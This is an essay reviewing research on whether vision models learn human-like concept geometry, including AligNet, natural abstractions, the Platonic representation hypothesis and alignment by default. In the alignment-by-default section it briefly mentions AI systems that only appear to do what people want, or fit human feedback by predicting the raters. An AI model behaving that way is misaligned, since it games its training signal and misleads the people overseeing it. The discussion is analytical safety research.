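Before AligNet, ViT-L had the best class-boundary score and the worst coarse score, barely above chance. This is consistent with its training loss, which rewards separating the categories but does not depend on how they are arranged.

Some networks score higher than the agreement between people, but this doesn't make their judgments more human than a person's. Five people judged each triplet. A network's score measures its agreement with the majority answer, while the human score measures each person's agreement with the majority of the other four. A network that has learned the typical answer can match the majority more often than an individual does.

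The improvement on fine triplets was smaller, and DINO didn't improve. The linear correction alone lowered the fine scores of all the supervised and DINO networks. Older similarity ratings show the same limit. SigLIP's correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.33 to 0.48 on average across five image sets that each show one kind of thing, such as animals or furniture, and from 0.39 to 0.71 on a set of mixed objects.

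AligNet also made the networks' uncertainty more human-like. On coarse triplets, the original networks' uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with how long people took to answer. After AligNet, the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.5.

The researchers acknowledge that their method ignores differences between individuals and cultures. It also ignores context, which mattered in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*.

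### Does a human-like geometry help with other tasks?

Training on human similarity judgments could help a network generalise from a few examples. The original ViT-B places lizards near some plants and fruits because they share colours, textures or backgrounds. If it is given one picture of a lizard labelled "animal", it may apply that label to a plant. After training with AligNet, lizards lie closer to other animals, so the same example is more informative.

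When networks had only one example per category, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also helped consistently on BREEDS, a set of tests in which the training and test images come from different subcategories. For example, a network might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on average.

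However, most of the few-shot improvement came from the teacher and the retraining method. Students of the uncorrected teacher improved nearly as much, so the human judgments added only a small but statistically significant benefit. The SigLIP networks also got slightly worse on corrupted images and on artistic renditions of objects. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger network, gained little or nothing on the robustness tests.

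The gLocal results are cleaner evidence that human-like geometry itself is useful, because no second network was involved. For CLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy with five examples rose by about two points, and the average score for detecting images outside a given category rose from 90.2 to 95.2 out of 100. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the transform to triplets with deliberately non-human answers. Performance either stayed the same or got substantially worse, so the benefit seems to depend on the answers being human.

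Another experiment gives direct evidence that the human judgments changed which images AligNet's students treat as similar. The researchers compared a student of the corrected teacher with a student of the uncorrected one. They chose 200 pairs of photographs, each pair from a single category, for which the two students' similarity scores differed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the pairs were in content. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the scores from the corrected teacher's student and −0.12 with those from the other student, which seemed to rely more on superficial features such as colour and style.

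### Concepts without gaps

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that human concepts are convex regions of a mental space, meaning that anything between two members of a concept also belongs to it. Dorszewski and colleagues tested whether networks with more convex concepts match human similarity judgments better. To measure convexity, they linked each image to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two images of the same broad category, and calculated the share of images on the path that belonged to that category.

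Convexity and odd-one-out accuracy rose together in the first half of the networks' layers. Fitting a linear correction to human answers raised the odd-one-out accuracy of six pretrained transformers by an average of 13.7 points. It also raised convexity by an average of 3.1 points, although convexity fell in one of the six.

The reverse did not hold. Fine-tuning the same networks to classify ImageNet raised convexity by 26.9 points on average but raised accuracy by only 0.6, and accuracy fell in some networks. Gathering each concept into a neat region is not enough to produce a human-like concept geometry, because a network can do so without placing related concepts near each other. For example, it might place fruit between cars and aeroplanes.

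### Learning from brain recordings

Human data other than similarity judgments can also help. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, used brain scans of three people viewing 1,200 photographs from 150 categories. They trained CLIP to make the relations among its representations more like those among the brain responses. Its odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 43.7% to 49.9%, averaged over versions each trained on one person's scans. On a scale where chance is 0 and the noise ceiling is 1, it rose from roughly 0.31 to 0.49.

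This is a large effect for so few people and pictures, but it may not come entirely from the scans. Training also used over 200,000 ImageNet photographs from the same categories, and category labels determined which photographs matched which scans, so the labels could have supplied some of the structure.

### Steering an image generator with human concepts

*CoCoG* (Wei, Zou and colleagues, 2024) connects human similarity judgments to a diffusion model. It first trains a small network to convert CLIP's representation of an image into 42 numbers, each standing for a concept such as "baked food" or "home tools". It fits this network to the THINGS answers in much the same way as VICE.

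The best version predicts 64.07% of choices on new triplets, slightly more than the 63.27% the researchers report for VICE. These triplets recombine objects the network had already learned about. Accuracy on new objects is 59.55%, a better measure of how well the network handles unfamiliar pictures.

CoCoG generates an image by running this process in reverse. A small diffusion model turns a list of concept values into a plausible CLIP representation. An existing add-on then feeds that representation to SDXL, which produces the picture. SDXL's weights never change. For generation, the researchers used a simpler concept network, which predicts 61.90% of choices.

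A person might be asked which of two reference pictures a third one resembles more. CoCoG picks a few concepts that are strong in one reference and weak in the third picture, such as "plant" or "many colors", and generates versions of the third picture in which those concepts are stronger. The picture changes gradually, and its predicted similarity to that reference rises.

Wei and colleagues describe this as manipulating human similarity judgments, but they did not show the generated pictures to people. They used the concept network both to predict the change in judgments and to check whether the pictures had the intended concepts, so an error in the network could affect both the steering and the test. Asking people to judge the generated pictures would show whether the method works.

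CoCoG shows that a generator can draw images from a description in human concept dimensions without being retrained. This provides little evidence about how the generator itself organizes concepts, because CLIP supplies the concepts and SDXL only has to draw what the CLIP representation specifies. A generator could do this very well even if the similarities between concepts in its own layers didn't match human judgments.

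### Were the concepts nearly there?

One interpretation is that simple corrections work because the networks had almost learned human concepts by themselves. The results for image-text networks support this best. For SigLIP, a linear correction based on 1,854 photographs raised the score from 0.29 to 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the ceiling. The correction also carried over to other pictures and tasks. On a separate dataset in which people arranged pictures on a screen, it raised SigLIP's correlation with human judgments from 0.28 to 0.74.

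On the other reading, human judgments supply something the training objective would never have produced. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that once a contrastive network has moved a group of images far enough from all the others, the group's exact position hardly affects the loss. Cats, for example, could then end up on either side of the space with almost the same loss. More data of the same kind might not help much, because the group's position would still hardly affect the loss.

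I think both readings are partly right for the image-text networks. They learned the distinctions in training, and human judgments then determined how much weight each distinction received. The correction also takes more human data than it might seem to. The teacher's matrix has about 1.3 million entries, and the researchers fitted it to millions of answers. AligNet kept most of its few-shot benefit when they used a hundredth of the generated triplets or of the images, but they did not reduce the number of human answers in that experiment, so we still don't know how few would be enough.

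The second reading is more plausible for supervised ImageNet networks, since a linear correction still leaves them far behind. But "never" is too strong even for them, because training on Mehta and Bonner's coarse labels also brought networks closer to people, without any human similarity judgments.

### Has anyone tried this with an image generator?

No published study appears to have applied the full AligNet procedure to an image generator. CapPa is the only student model that learned to generate anything, and it generates captions, so its large gain from a linear correction is evidence only about learning to describe images.

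The closest tests involve BEiT and data2vec, which learn by predicting hidden parts of an image or of its representation. Dorszewski and colleagues' linear correction raised BEiT's base version from 37.0% to 50.1% and data2vec's from 41.2% to 54.8%. Both remain well below the 61% that corrected image-text networks reach, so predicting hidden parts may not teach a network all the distinctions people use. With a linear probe, Stable Diffusion did better than both, but it had also learned from captions.

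Researchers could extend AligNet to a diffusion model fairly easily by adding its triplet loss to the denoising loss, much as REPA adds a term for matching DINOv2, and could then check whether the model still generates good pictures. A higher THINGS score alone would be weak evidence of what the model had learned from generation, since even a randomly initialized network can learn the task from AligNet. A better test would compare the linear correction with full retraining, ideally in a diffusion model that had never learned from captions. If the linear correction achieved nearly all of the gain from full retraining, as it does for SigLIP, the model had probably learned the relevant distinctions from images alone.

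## What the results say about the natural abstraction hypothesis

A diffusion model that learned human-like concepts from images alone would be good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the hypothesis, which has three parts. The first, which he calls abstractability, is that a short summary of a thing captures nearly everything about it that helps predict distant parts of the world. For example, a rotating gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but its angle and speed are nearly enough to predict what the rest of the machine will do. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that many kinds of learner, including neural networks, learn roughly the same summaries.

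*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) identifies a further claim in Wentworth's account, that natural concepts form a roughly discrete set. For example, a gear's speed and its temperature are both natural summaries, but a weighted sum of the two is not. If every such mixture were equally natural, two learners could each have a concept close to "cat" and still disagree about many cases.

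### Redundant information and natural latents

Most details of a thing have no predictable effect far away. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a mouse fleeing a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each of its hairs moves. Information that persists over a distance tends to exist in many places at once. For instance, you can estimate how fast a whole gear is turning from any small patch of it. Wentworth calls this redundant information and proposes that natural abstractions are functions of it.

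Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the idea into two conditions. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Λ is a natural latent over two observations X₁ and X₂ if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

The first condition, mediation, means that once Λ is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. The second condition, redundancy, means that either observation alone must reveal Λ. H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observation. The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. It can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecules in distant chunks move independently.

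Suppose a photograph shows a cat or a candelabra with equal probability, and someone cuts it in half so that either half is enough to identify the object. Each half also has a 50% chance of a smudge, independently of everything else. The left half then shows a cat and has a smudge with probability 1/4, and so does the right half. If the halves were independent, both would do so with probability 1/16, but the actual probability is 1/8. Given that the photograph shows a cat, each half has a smudge with probability 1/2 and both do with probability 1/4, which is the product. The kind of object is therefore a natural latent, because it explains the whole connection between the halves and either half reveals it. The smudge on the left half is not a natural latent, because the right half gives no information about it.

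Suppose a second learner's latent consists of the object and the left smudge together. This latent also explains the connection between the halves, and ignoring the smudge recovers the kind of object. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. If two learners make the same predictions about two observations, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation, then the first learner's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's exactly when the first's is a natural latent. The result holds approximately when the conditions do.

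The theorem does not constrain distances, however. If the second learner gives the smudge much more weight than the object, a smudged cat will lie closer to a smudged candelabra than to a clean cat. This learner would do badly on the odd-one-out task even though it fully meets the theorem's conditions.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the concept is easy to extract, either. Chan and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, as in cryptography. Its output contains all the information in the input, but in an unusable form. Wentworth agreed that the theory had neglected how learners encode their concepts and said this had become his main research topic.

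### Three predictions of different strength

Convergence could therefore mean at least three things for a model trained only on images.

| Reading of convergence | Prediction | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Human concepts dominate the representation | High zero-shot scores | Poor for masked autoencoders and Stable Diffusion |
| Human concepts are easy to decode | High scores after a linear correction | Moderate for models that predict hidden parts, good for DINOv2 |
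| The information is there in some form | Some function recovers human concepts | Nearly impossible to fail |

The last reading is too weak to test in practice. A photograph contains the information that it shows a cat, so any representation that preserves the photograph also contains that information.

The results weigh against the strong reading of the hypothesis, on which learning to predict images is enough to produce human concept geometry. Stable Diffusion's own distances match human judgments only about a third of the way from chance to the noise ceiling, even though the model also learned from captions. The masked autoencoder in Vera's comparison matched people worse than any other trained network. In the experiments that varied the objective, purely generative training rarely did best. However, nobody appears to have used THINGS to test a diffusion model trained without captions,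 which is the most relevant case.

The evidence for decodable concepts is better. After a linear correction, BEiT and data2vec, which learn by predicting hidden parts of an image or its representation, get about 50% and 63% of the way from chance to the ceiling. DINOv2, which learned without captions and is not a generator in the sense used here, gets about 80% of the way, almost as far as the image-text model SigLIP. This may be the best evidence of convergence in the results so far, because it suggests that a model can learn most of the distinctions people use to compare objects without captions.

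The correction is fitted to millions of human answers, so some of the agreement in these scores comes from the fitting. Researchers could control for this by applying the same correction to an untrained network and to raw pixels, then counting only how much the trained models improve on those baselines.

### Why matching views might work better than generating

The natural latents theorem suggests why DINOv2 might do better than a generator. DINO-style training requires a network to match different crops of one photograph, which it can do only with information that each crop contains. This is close to the redundancy condition. A generator has to model how the parts of an image fit together, which is closer to mediation. In the smudge example, the cluttered latent met the mediation condition and contained the concept, but it also contained details that could dominate its distances. If this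 explanation is right, human concepts should be decodable from a generator but not necessarily dominant in it.

The results fit this only loosely. Barlow Twins and SwAV also learn by matching views, and their zero-shot scores are slightly below those of Stable Diffusion. These networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

Redundant information also may not correspond to human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which one can recover from many small patches of a picture. Lighting and artistic style are redundant in the same way, and Stable Diffusion is very good at recognising style when researchers compare images through its attention layers. A generator that gives style and lighting a lot of weight could be tracking good abstractions of a photograph that differ from the ones people use to decide whether a cat belongs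 with a dog.

One difficulty is that the definition depends on how one divides the world into observations. Two patches of one photograph share its lighting, while photographs of two different cats share mainly the kind of animal. Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two particles that are always either both on the left or both on the right. Their positions share one bit of information, but the same system can be described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which may share none. Wentworth replied that the local structure of space and time strongly favours one way of dividing things up. That seems reasonable for physics, but it doesn't fully solve the problem for photographs, because it is natural to treat either patches or whole photographs as the observations.

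### How much do captions count?

When a model trained with captions matches human similarity judgments, that is weak evidence that it converged on human concepts independently. Captions already sort the world into human categories, so training a network to predict or match them directly rewards using those categories. SigLIP's concepts need only a linear correction to match people's very closely, but this match doesn't show whether SigLIP learned the structure from the world or from what people wrote.

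Leaving out captions doesn't remove human influence entirely. People decide what to photograph, put it in the middle of the frame and publish the pictures they like, so a model trained only on these pictures still learns from a selection that reflects human interests. Footage from cameras that nobody aims, such as those fixed to buildings or vehicles, would reflect those interests less.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that concepts come mostly from the world, so testing it requires learners that didn't get their concepts from us. People also learn many of their concepts from other people's words, so this standard is arguably too strict for testing the weaker claim that AI systems trained on human culture will end up with human concepts.

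### Chan, Lang and Jenner on the missing tests

Chan and colleagues' main practical complaint was that almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, nobody had run major empirical tests. They also argued that the theorems gave little support to its central claims. No theorem showed that many learners would adopt the same abstractions, that the abstractions were discrete or that they had few dimensions. Some described only what happens at infinite distance, whereas a gear's speed, for example, is useful to someone nearby and irrelevant very far away.

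Wentworth accepted much of this, including the points about infinite distance and missing theoretical support. On experiments, he replied that he was trying to reach the right answers quickly, not to build a defensible case for others. He had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He also thought the details still in doubt were the ones for which it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. One of the three authors later stood by the criticisms and had the impression that people now discussed natural abstractions much less.

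*Natural Latents* has since addressed part of the theoretical complaint, because its theorems apply to finite systems and allow for approximation. It does not show that real networks learn natural latents. The similarity experiments are closer to the missing tests, although researchers designed them for other purposes. They compare many networks with people on the same 1,854 concepts, and they would have strongly supported the hypothesis if every kind of network had scored near the ceiling without any fitting.

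Wentworth's worry about measurement also applies to these results. A low odd-one-out score could mean that a network lacks a concept, mixes it with other concepts, or gives it little weight. Only the first two would count against the hypothesis.

### Does agreement come from the world or from the learners?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners share abstractions almost entirely because the learners themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". Even two systems with the same senses and the same limits can form different abstractions if they have different goals. The essay's example is a game on a grid of 6 by 6 pixels. One player gets points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the outer rim white and the middle black. If memory is scarce, the first player will probably find a concept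 of "top half" useful, and the second a concept of "outer rim". The author suspects that neither would form the other's concept.

The essay then considers limiting the hypothesis to learners with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. This would protect the hypothesis from counterexamples, but would reduce it almost to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that the hypothesis doesn't need most of these conditions, although learners must share most of their environment. But if sufficiently general and capable learners with different goals and constraints failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. Narrower learners might use only some of the natural abstractions, but should still draw them from the same discrete set.

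This reply makes the image experiments more informative. Training objectives are a kind of selection pressure, and networks trained on the same photographs share an environment. Differences between their concept geometries should therefore be evidence against the hypothesis, unless the networks are too narrow. They are probably quite narrow, since a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories doesn't need to represent that a crown and a throne both belong to a monarch.

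However, if the hypothesis is right, even narrow networks should not blend concepts together, and some seem to. VGG-16, for example, seems to mix animals with cages. In the comparison by Mahner and colleagues, people could interpret nearly all the dimensions that networks shared most, but few of those they shared least. The shared dimensions fit what the hypothesis predicts. The others suggest that networks also rely heavily on properties that are not natural abstractions in Wentworth's sense, although the method used to extract the dimensions could have produced some of the mixed or uninterpretable ones.

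### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in 2026, lies between these positions. Under this hypothesis, learners should arrive at similar concepts if they have similar data and face similar pressures, and changes in either could make their concepts diverge. The analogy is to the evolution of body shapes. Sharks and dolphins look alike because both had to swim fast, even though their ancestors were very different. But their shape also depended on having a spine, and squid, which have none, evolved another solution.

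An image classifier may label ordinary pictures of apples correctly and then call one a toaster after a change that people barely notice. Its concept of an apple matches ours on natural photographs but not much beyond them. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, one change turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline, with the white areas serving as snow. The human-like concepts seem to have depended on the requirement for consistency across resolutions as well as on the photographs.

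Most of the similarity results fit this hypothesis better than the strong version of Wentworth's. With the same photographs and architecture, networks trained on eight broad labels matched human similarity judgments much more closely than networks trained on 1,000 narrow ones. Label smoothing may also account for a large difference in scores. Such choices should matter less if the world alone determined concept geometry.

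But the convergent abstraction hypothesis is also much easier to satisfy, because after seeing a result, one can nearly always find some pressure that the two learners did or didn't share. It would be more useful if its supporters named the important pressures in advance. They might predict that a generator trained on video will match people better than one trained on still images, because predicting motion requires treating an object as one thing as it moves. If the video generator did no better, that would count against their account of which pressures matter.

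The two hypotheses also overlap. Natural latents could be one reason learners converge, in which case the disagreement would be about how many human concepts natural latents explain.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related claim, better known in machine learning, that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways.

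Much of their evidence came from 1,024 pictures with matching captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for more capable language models. Several studies in 2026 have re-examined what this overlap shows.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two sources of bias in measures of similarity between models. Representations with more dimensions can look similar by chance, and models with more layers offer more chances to find a good match. To correct for both, they shuffled the pairs many times and measured how much similarity remained. After this correction, the correlation between the language models' ability and a standard measure of overall similarity fell from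 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested the neighbour result on more data. DINOv2 and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pairs, but 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a picture of a car to the same loosely related example because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model can match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

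*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates which things are related from how far apart they are. It finds that agreement about relations extends beyond close neighbours to the overall structure, while agreement about distances is much weaker.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strictness. Two models can agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, so they can pass one test and fail another. Shi and colleagues also question some of the revisions, showing that the correction for the number of layers can itself remove a trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. The drop that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to scale, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger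 collection. About 88% of the relations that models share in You and colleagues' overall structure are links between nearest neighbours, so that measure mostly captures the same thing as the local one.

### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

None of these four revisions compares models with human similarity judgments. Networks could converge because they share training data, architectures and methods. They could also differ from human judgment in the same ways, as VGG-16 and CLIP do in their bias towards visual properties.

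Two networks can make the same odd-one-out choices without agreeing on exact distances, because each choice depends only on the order of three distances. Agreeing on close neighbours, however, is far from enough. If each of the 1,854 THINGS concepts has ten nearest neighbours, only about 2% to 3% of random triplets will contain a pair of neighbours, so two networks could agree on every neighbour and still choose differently on most of the other triplets.

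Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified kind of contrastive learning, two learners with different contrastive objectives end up with the same order of distances if they have enough data, although the distances themselves differ. Such learners would always choose the same odd one out. The result doesn't cover generative training, and some of the theory's predictions failed on trained networks outside its assumptions, so it is only a hint that some differences in objective may matter less than others.

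Under the Platonic hypothesis, capable models approach a shared model of reality. If human perception has approached it too, more capable models should match people better, which can be tested. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument about brain activity. It notes that Huh and colleagues discuss agreement with brains only briefly, and predicts from their hypothesis that larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that combine several kinds of input will match brains better.

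So far, making image models more capable has not reliably made their similarity judgments more like those of humans. In the survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues, a very large training dataset seemed to help, but higher labelling accuracy and more parameters did not. Among image generators, SDXL did worse than the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the benchmarks that Song and colleagues used.

### Are similarity judgments a fair test?

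Two learners can have all the same concepts and still disagree about which things are similar. One person might group a tomato with a lipstick because both are red, while another groups it with milk because both are food, even though both people know what "red" and "food" mean. The disagreements over THINGS triplets suggest that people who presumably share most everyday concepts often weight them differently.

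A low zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks human concepts. Wentworth's hypothesis is mainly about which concepts learners have, and a linear probe tests that more directly.

Probing can be too lenient a test, though, because with enough human answers, a probe may find directions in a large representation that the network hardly uses. One way to check would be to probe for groupings that nobody would call natural, such as a random set of objects or a fixed mixture of "animal" and "metal". If these were as easy to decode as "animal" alone, the success of probing would provide little evidence about natural abstractions. If natural concepts are discrete, the human concepts should be clearly easier to decode than these groupings.

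The weight a learner gives each concept also matters to the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must have identified most of the possible meanings beforehand. But one picture of a cat on a sofa fits "cat", "sofa" and "indoors" equally well. If the word being taught is "cat", a learner that gives most weight to background will guess wrong, even if it has the concept. So the argument from quick learning works only if people and machines share some sense of which concepts are likely, which is closer to what a zero-shot score measures.

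Researchers could combine the two tests by measuring how many examples a simple classifier needs to learn to apply a concept as people do. They could train the classifier on the representation of a diffusion model trained without captions, starting with one example and repeatedly doubling the number. If one or two examples were enough, the concept would be prominent in the model's representation. If the classifier needed hundreds, the concept would be decodable but not dominant. If it never did well, the model might lack the concept or store it in a form that a simple classifier can't use. Repeating the test on DINOv2 and an untrained network would show how much of the result came from learning to generate images.

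## What the results say about teaching AI human values

If AI systems pick up human concepts on their own, teaching them human values might mostly mean pointing at something they already represent. Wentworth made this case in 2020, in an argument known as alignment by default. It goes roughly like this:

1. A model that predicts the world well enough must contain human values, because people's values affect what they do. Even a simulation of every molecule in a person would contain them, but nobody would know where to look.
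2. Real networks can't track every molecule, so they have to use summaries. This would explain why many networks represent "tree" in a simple form, such as one neuron or one direction in a layer.
3. Human values are probably part of such a summary too. Wentworth compares them to the branching patterns of trees. A network trained only to predict would therefore probably represent them in a simple form.
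4. Developers then train a second system on data about what people want, and give it access to the first. The data will be flawed, but the easiest way to fit them may be to use the ready-made representation of human values.
5. Developers try many kinds of training data and keep the systems that seem to do what people want.

Wentworth put the chance that prediction leads to a simple representation of human values at about 70%. If it does, he gave the rest of the argument a 10% to 20% chance of working, and he estimated the chance that the whole argument works at about 10%. For the long run, in which AI systems help to build their successors, he suggested about half that.

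Most of the doubt comes from steps 4 and 5. Data about what people want are only a proxy for their values. The data have to be accurate enough to single out those values, but too noisy for the system to learn how they were produced. Otherwise, the system could fit the data better by predicting the raters. Wentworth concedes that there may be no data that meet both conditions. A critic added that a good predictor would also represent what various groups say about values, and that this would fit the data better than the values themselves. Even if the data were suitable, developers who keep whatever seems to work might select systems that only appear to do what people want. Wentworth expected this to be the main way the plan would fail.

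THINGS has the proxy problem on a small scale, because a network that fits the dataset's answers perfectly has learned the quick judgments of crowd workers, including their quirks.

The image results bear mainly on step 2. Linear corrections work for image-text models and DINOv2, which is decent evidence that networks can represent objects such as cats and candelabras in a simple form. This is much weaker evidence for step 3, since a generator can produce convincing photographs of people without representing why they act as they do.

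### Values and the things people value

Wentworth later said that his argument had blurred an important distinction between human values and their inputs, meaning the things people care about. He now considers it at least 85% likely that the inputs are natural abstractions, but is agnostic about the values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. Two people can share the concept of liberty and still disagree about how much of it to give up for safety.

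In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that people care about things like trees and windows, and hardly ever about quantum fields, so knowing which abstractions are natural would greatly narrow the search for human values. He also points out that people's values apply to the things in their model of the world, which need not correspond to anything in the world itself. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that some of them do. If someone wants an AI system to keep their cat safe, the system also needs a concept that matches what that person means by "cat".

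Similarity judgments are one way to check for such a match, so they are more relevant to this narrower claim than to the original one. But THINGS leaves out abstract concepts such as liberty and friendship.

A mismatch in concepts could also make values harder to learn from behaviour. Rane and colleagues argue that a system may need to model human concepts before it can infer people's values from what they do. Suppose a system watches someone move hot cups away from the edge of a table whenever a toddler comes near. If it represents toddlers and dogs as the same kind of thing, it may conclude that the person is protecting dogs as well. Watching the person around dogs could correct this, but only if the system can tell dogs and toddlers apart.

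### An experiment on learning which actions are moral

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether a human-like similarity structure helps a system learn which actions people approve of. In the simulated version, each of 50 actions has a random morality score between −3 and 3. In each round, the learner chooses one of ten actions and receives a reward equal to that action's score plus noise. It counts as having learned the task once it picks one of the best actions five times in a row.

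The learner also receives a table of how similar the actions are, which lets it generalise from one action to another. In the perfect version, the similarity of actions i and j is

s(i, j) = 6 − |mᵢ − mⱼ|

so two actions with scores of 2.9 and 2.7 have a similarity of 5.8. After a good reward for one, the learner will expect a good reward for the other. To lower representational alignment, the researchers replaced between 0 and 50 of the scores with random ones and recomputed the table. They measured representational alignment as the rank correlation between the corrupted table and the true one.

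A second version used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, and 200 others rated how similar pairs of actions were. The researchers tried similarity tables from 16 language embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and from three GPT models. They also tried increasingly corrupted versions of the human table.

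| Rank correlation of representational alignment with | Simulated actions, three learners | Human table, corrupted | Embedding models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Immoral actions taken | −0.70 to −0.80 | −0.89 | −0.31 |
| Number of different actions tried | −0.66 to −0.77 | −0.83 | −0.25 |
| Rounds needed to learn the task | −0.61 to −0.74 | not reported | not reported |

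With a more accurate similarity table, the simulated learner earned more reward, learned faster and took fewer immoral actions while learning. The reduction in immoral actions matters if a system has to learn from real people, because its mistakes would harm them. Below a certain level of representational alignment, the learner did worse than one that ignored similarity.

The researchers changed only the table in the simulation, so the table caused the differences in the results. But those differences were close to guaranteed, because the researchers computed the true table from the same scores that determine the rewards. A perfect table therefore already shows which actions have nearly equal rewards. Human similarity judgments don't usually contain that information. For example, people might find stealing a coin and returning a coin quite similar because both involve a coin.

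The version with human ratings is a better test because participants judged similarity without being told to consider morality. The human table still beat every model's table, so ordinary similarity judgments seem to contain information about what people find acceptable.

The correlations for the embedding models are the most relevant to real AI systems, and they are weak. A rank correlation of 0.24 means representational alignment accounts for about 6% of the variation in how the models rank on reward. Wynn and colleagues report it as highly significant, but with only 16 models, a correlation this small could easily arise by chance. Their calculation presumably counts repeated runs of the same model as separate cases. The models also differ in other ways that could affect reward. For example, GPT-3.5's similarity ratings matched people's poorly (0.15) but still led to good performance.

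None of the models matched human similarity ratings very well. The highest correlation was 0.40, for GPT-4, so the experiment can't show what would happen with a model that matched them closely. It also covers only justice, one aspect of morality, as rated by English-speaking internet users in the United States.

The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that a good similarity structure helps a learner generalise from feedback about values, much as AligNet helped networks learn categories from few examples. The experiment can't show that a system with such a structure will adopt human values, because the reward determines what the learner pursues.

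### Do image generators leave anything important out?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) uses image generators to argue that AI systems could learn human values quite accurately. She is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. In one of his examples, an AI system has all human values except a dislike of boredom and fills the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

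Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical human face. But image generators trained on faces almost never leave out the nose. She shows eight pictures from a website of generated faces, without selecting the best, and says that nearly all the faces there look normal, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system that learns values from a lot of data might avoid such omissions.

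The argument is persuasive about completeness, since a generator does seem to learn every major part of a complicated human concept without anyone having to list the parts. Stable Diffusion's low odd-one-out scores don't contradict this, because a model can draw cats and dogs accurately while placing them far apart in its representation.

Teaching values differs from teaching faces, however, because people are much worse at recognising a good future or a good plan than at recognising a face. They can easily check whether a generated face is right, but the training data for values would contain mistakes that nobody had noticed.

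### The most face-like image

The website uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces pictures and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real photographs, each trained against the other. Critics of Grace's argument expect that if a system searched for the most face-like image possible, meaning the one with the highest score from a discriminator or a face classifier, the result would not look human.

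Defenders of the argument replied that nobody uses a generator this way. One of them set a GAN's random input to its most probable value and got a normal face. The critics answered that people don't want the most probable output from a powerful AI system. Someone who asks for a brilliant essay doesn't want the most typical one, and there may be no examples of the superhuman results people hope for. The system then has to search for something that scores highly, so the score has to stay accurate on outputs unlike any in the training data.

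One compromise is to search for a picture that is both realistic and face-like, by maximising

log p(x) + λ · log p(face | x)

where x is the picture and λ sets how much being face-like counts. The first term comes from a generative model and penalises pictures unlike those it was trained on. A defender suggested that AI systems could plan in a similar way, by combining a model of realistic futures with a measure of how good each one is. A critic objected that this trades quality for typicality, because the best futures may look very unusual today. The critic also predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce strange faces, or none, when guided by a face classifier. This would be a fairly simple experiment to run.

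The generative term also has problems. Fukiage found that plain pictures are easier to predict than busy ones, so a search for the lowest loss might end at a nearly blank picture.

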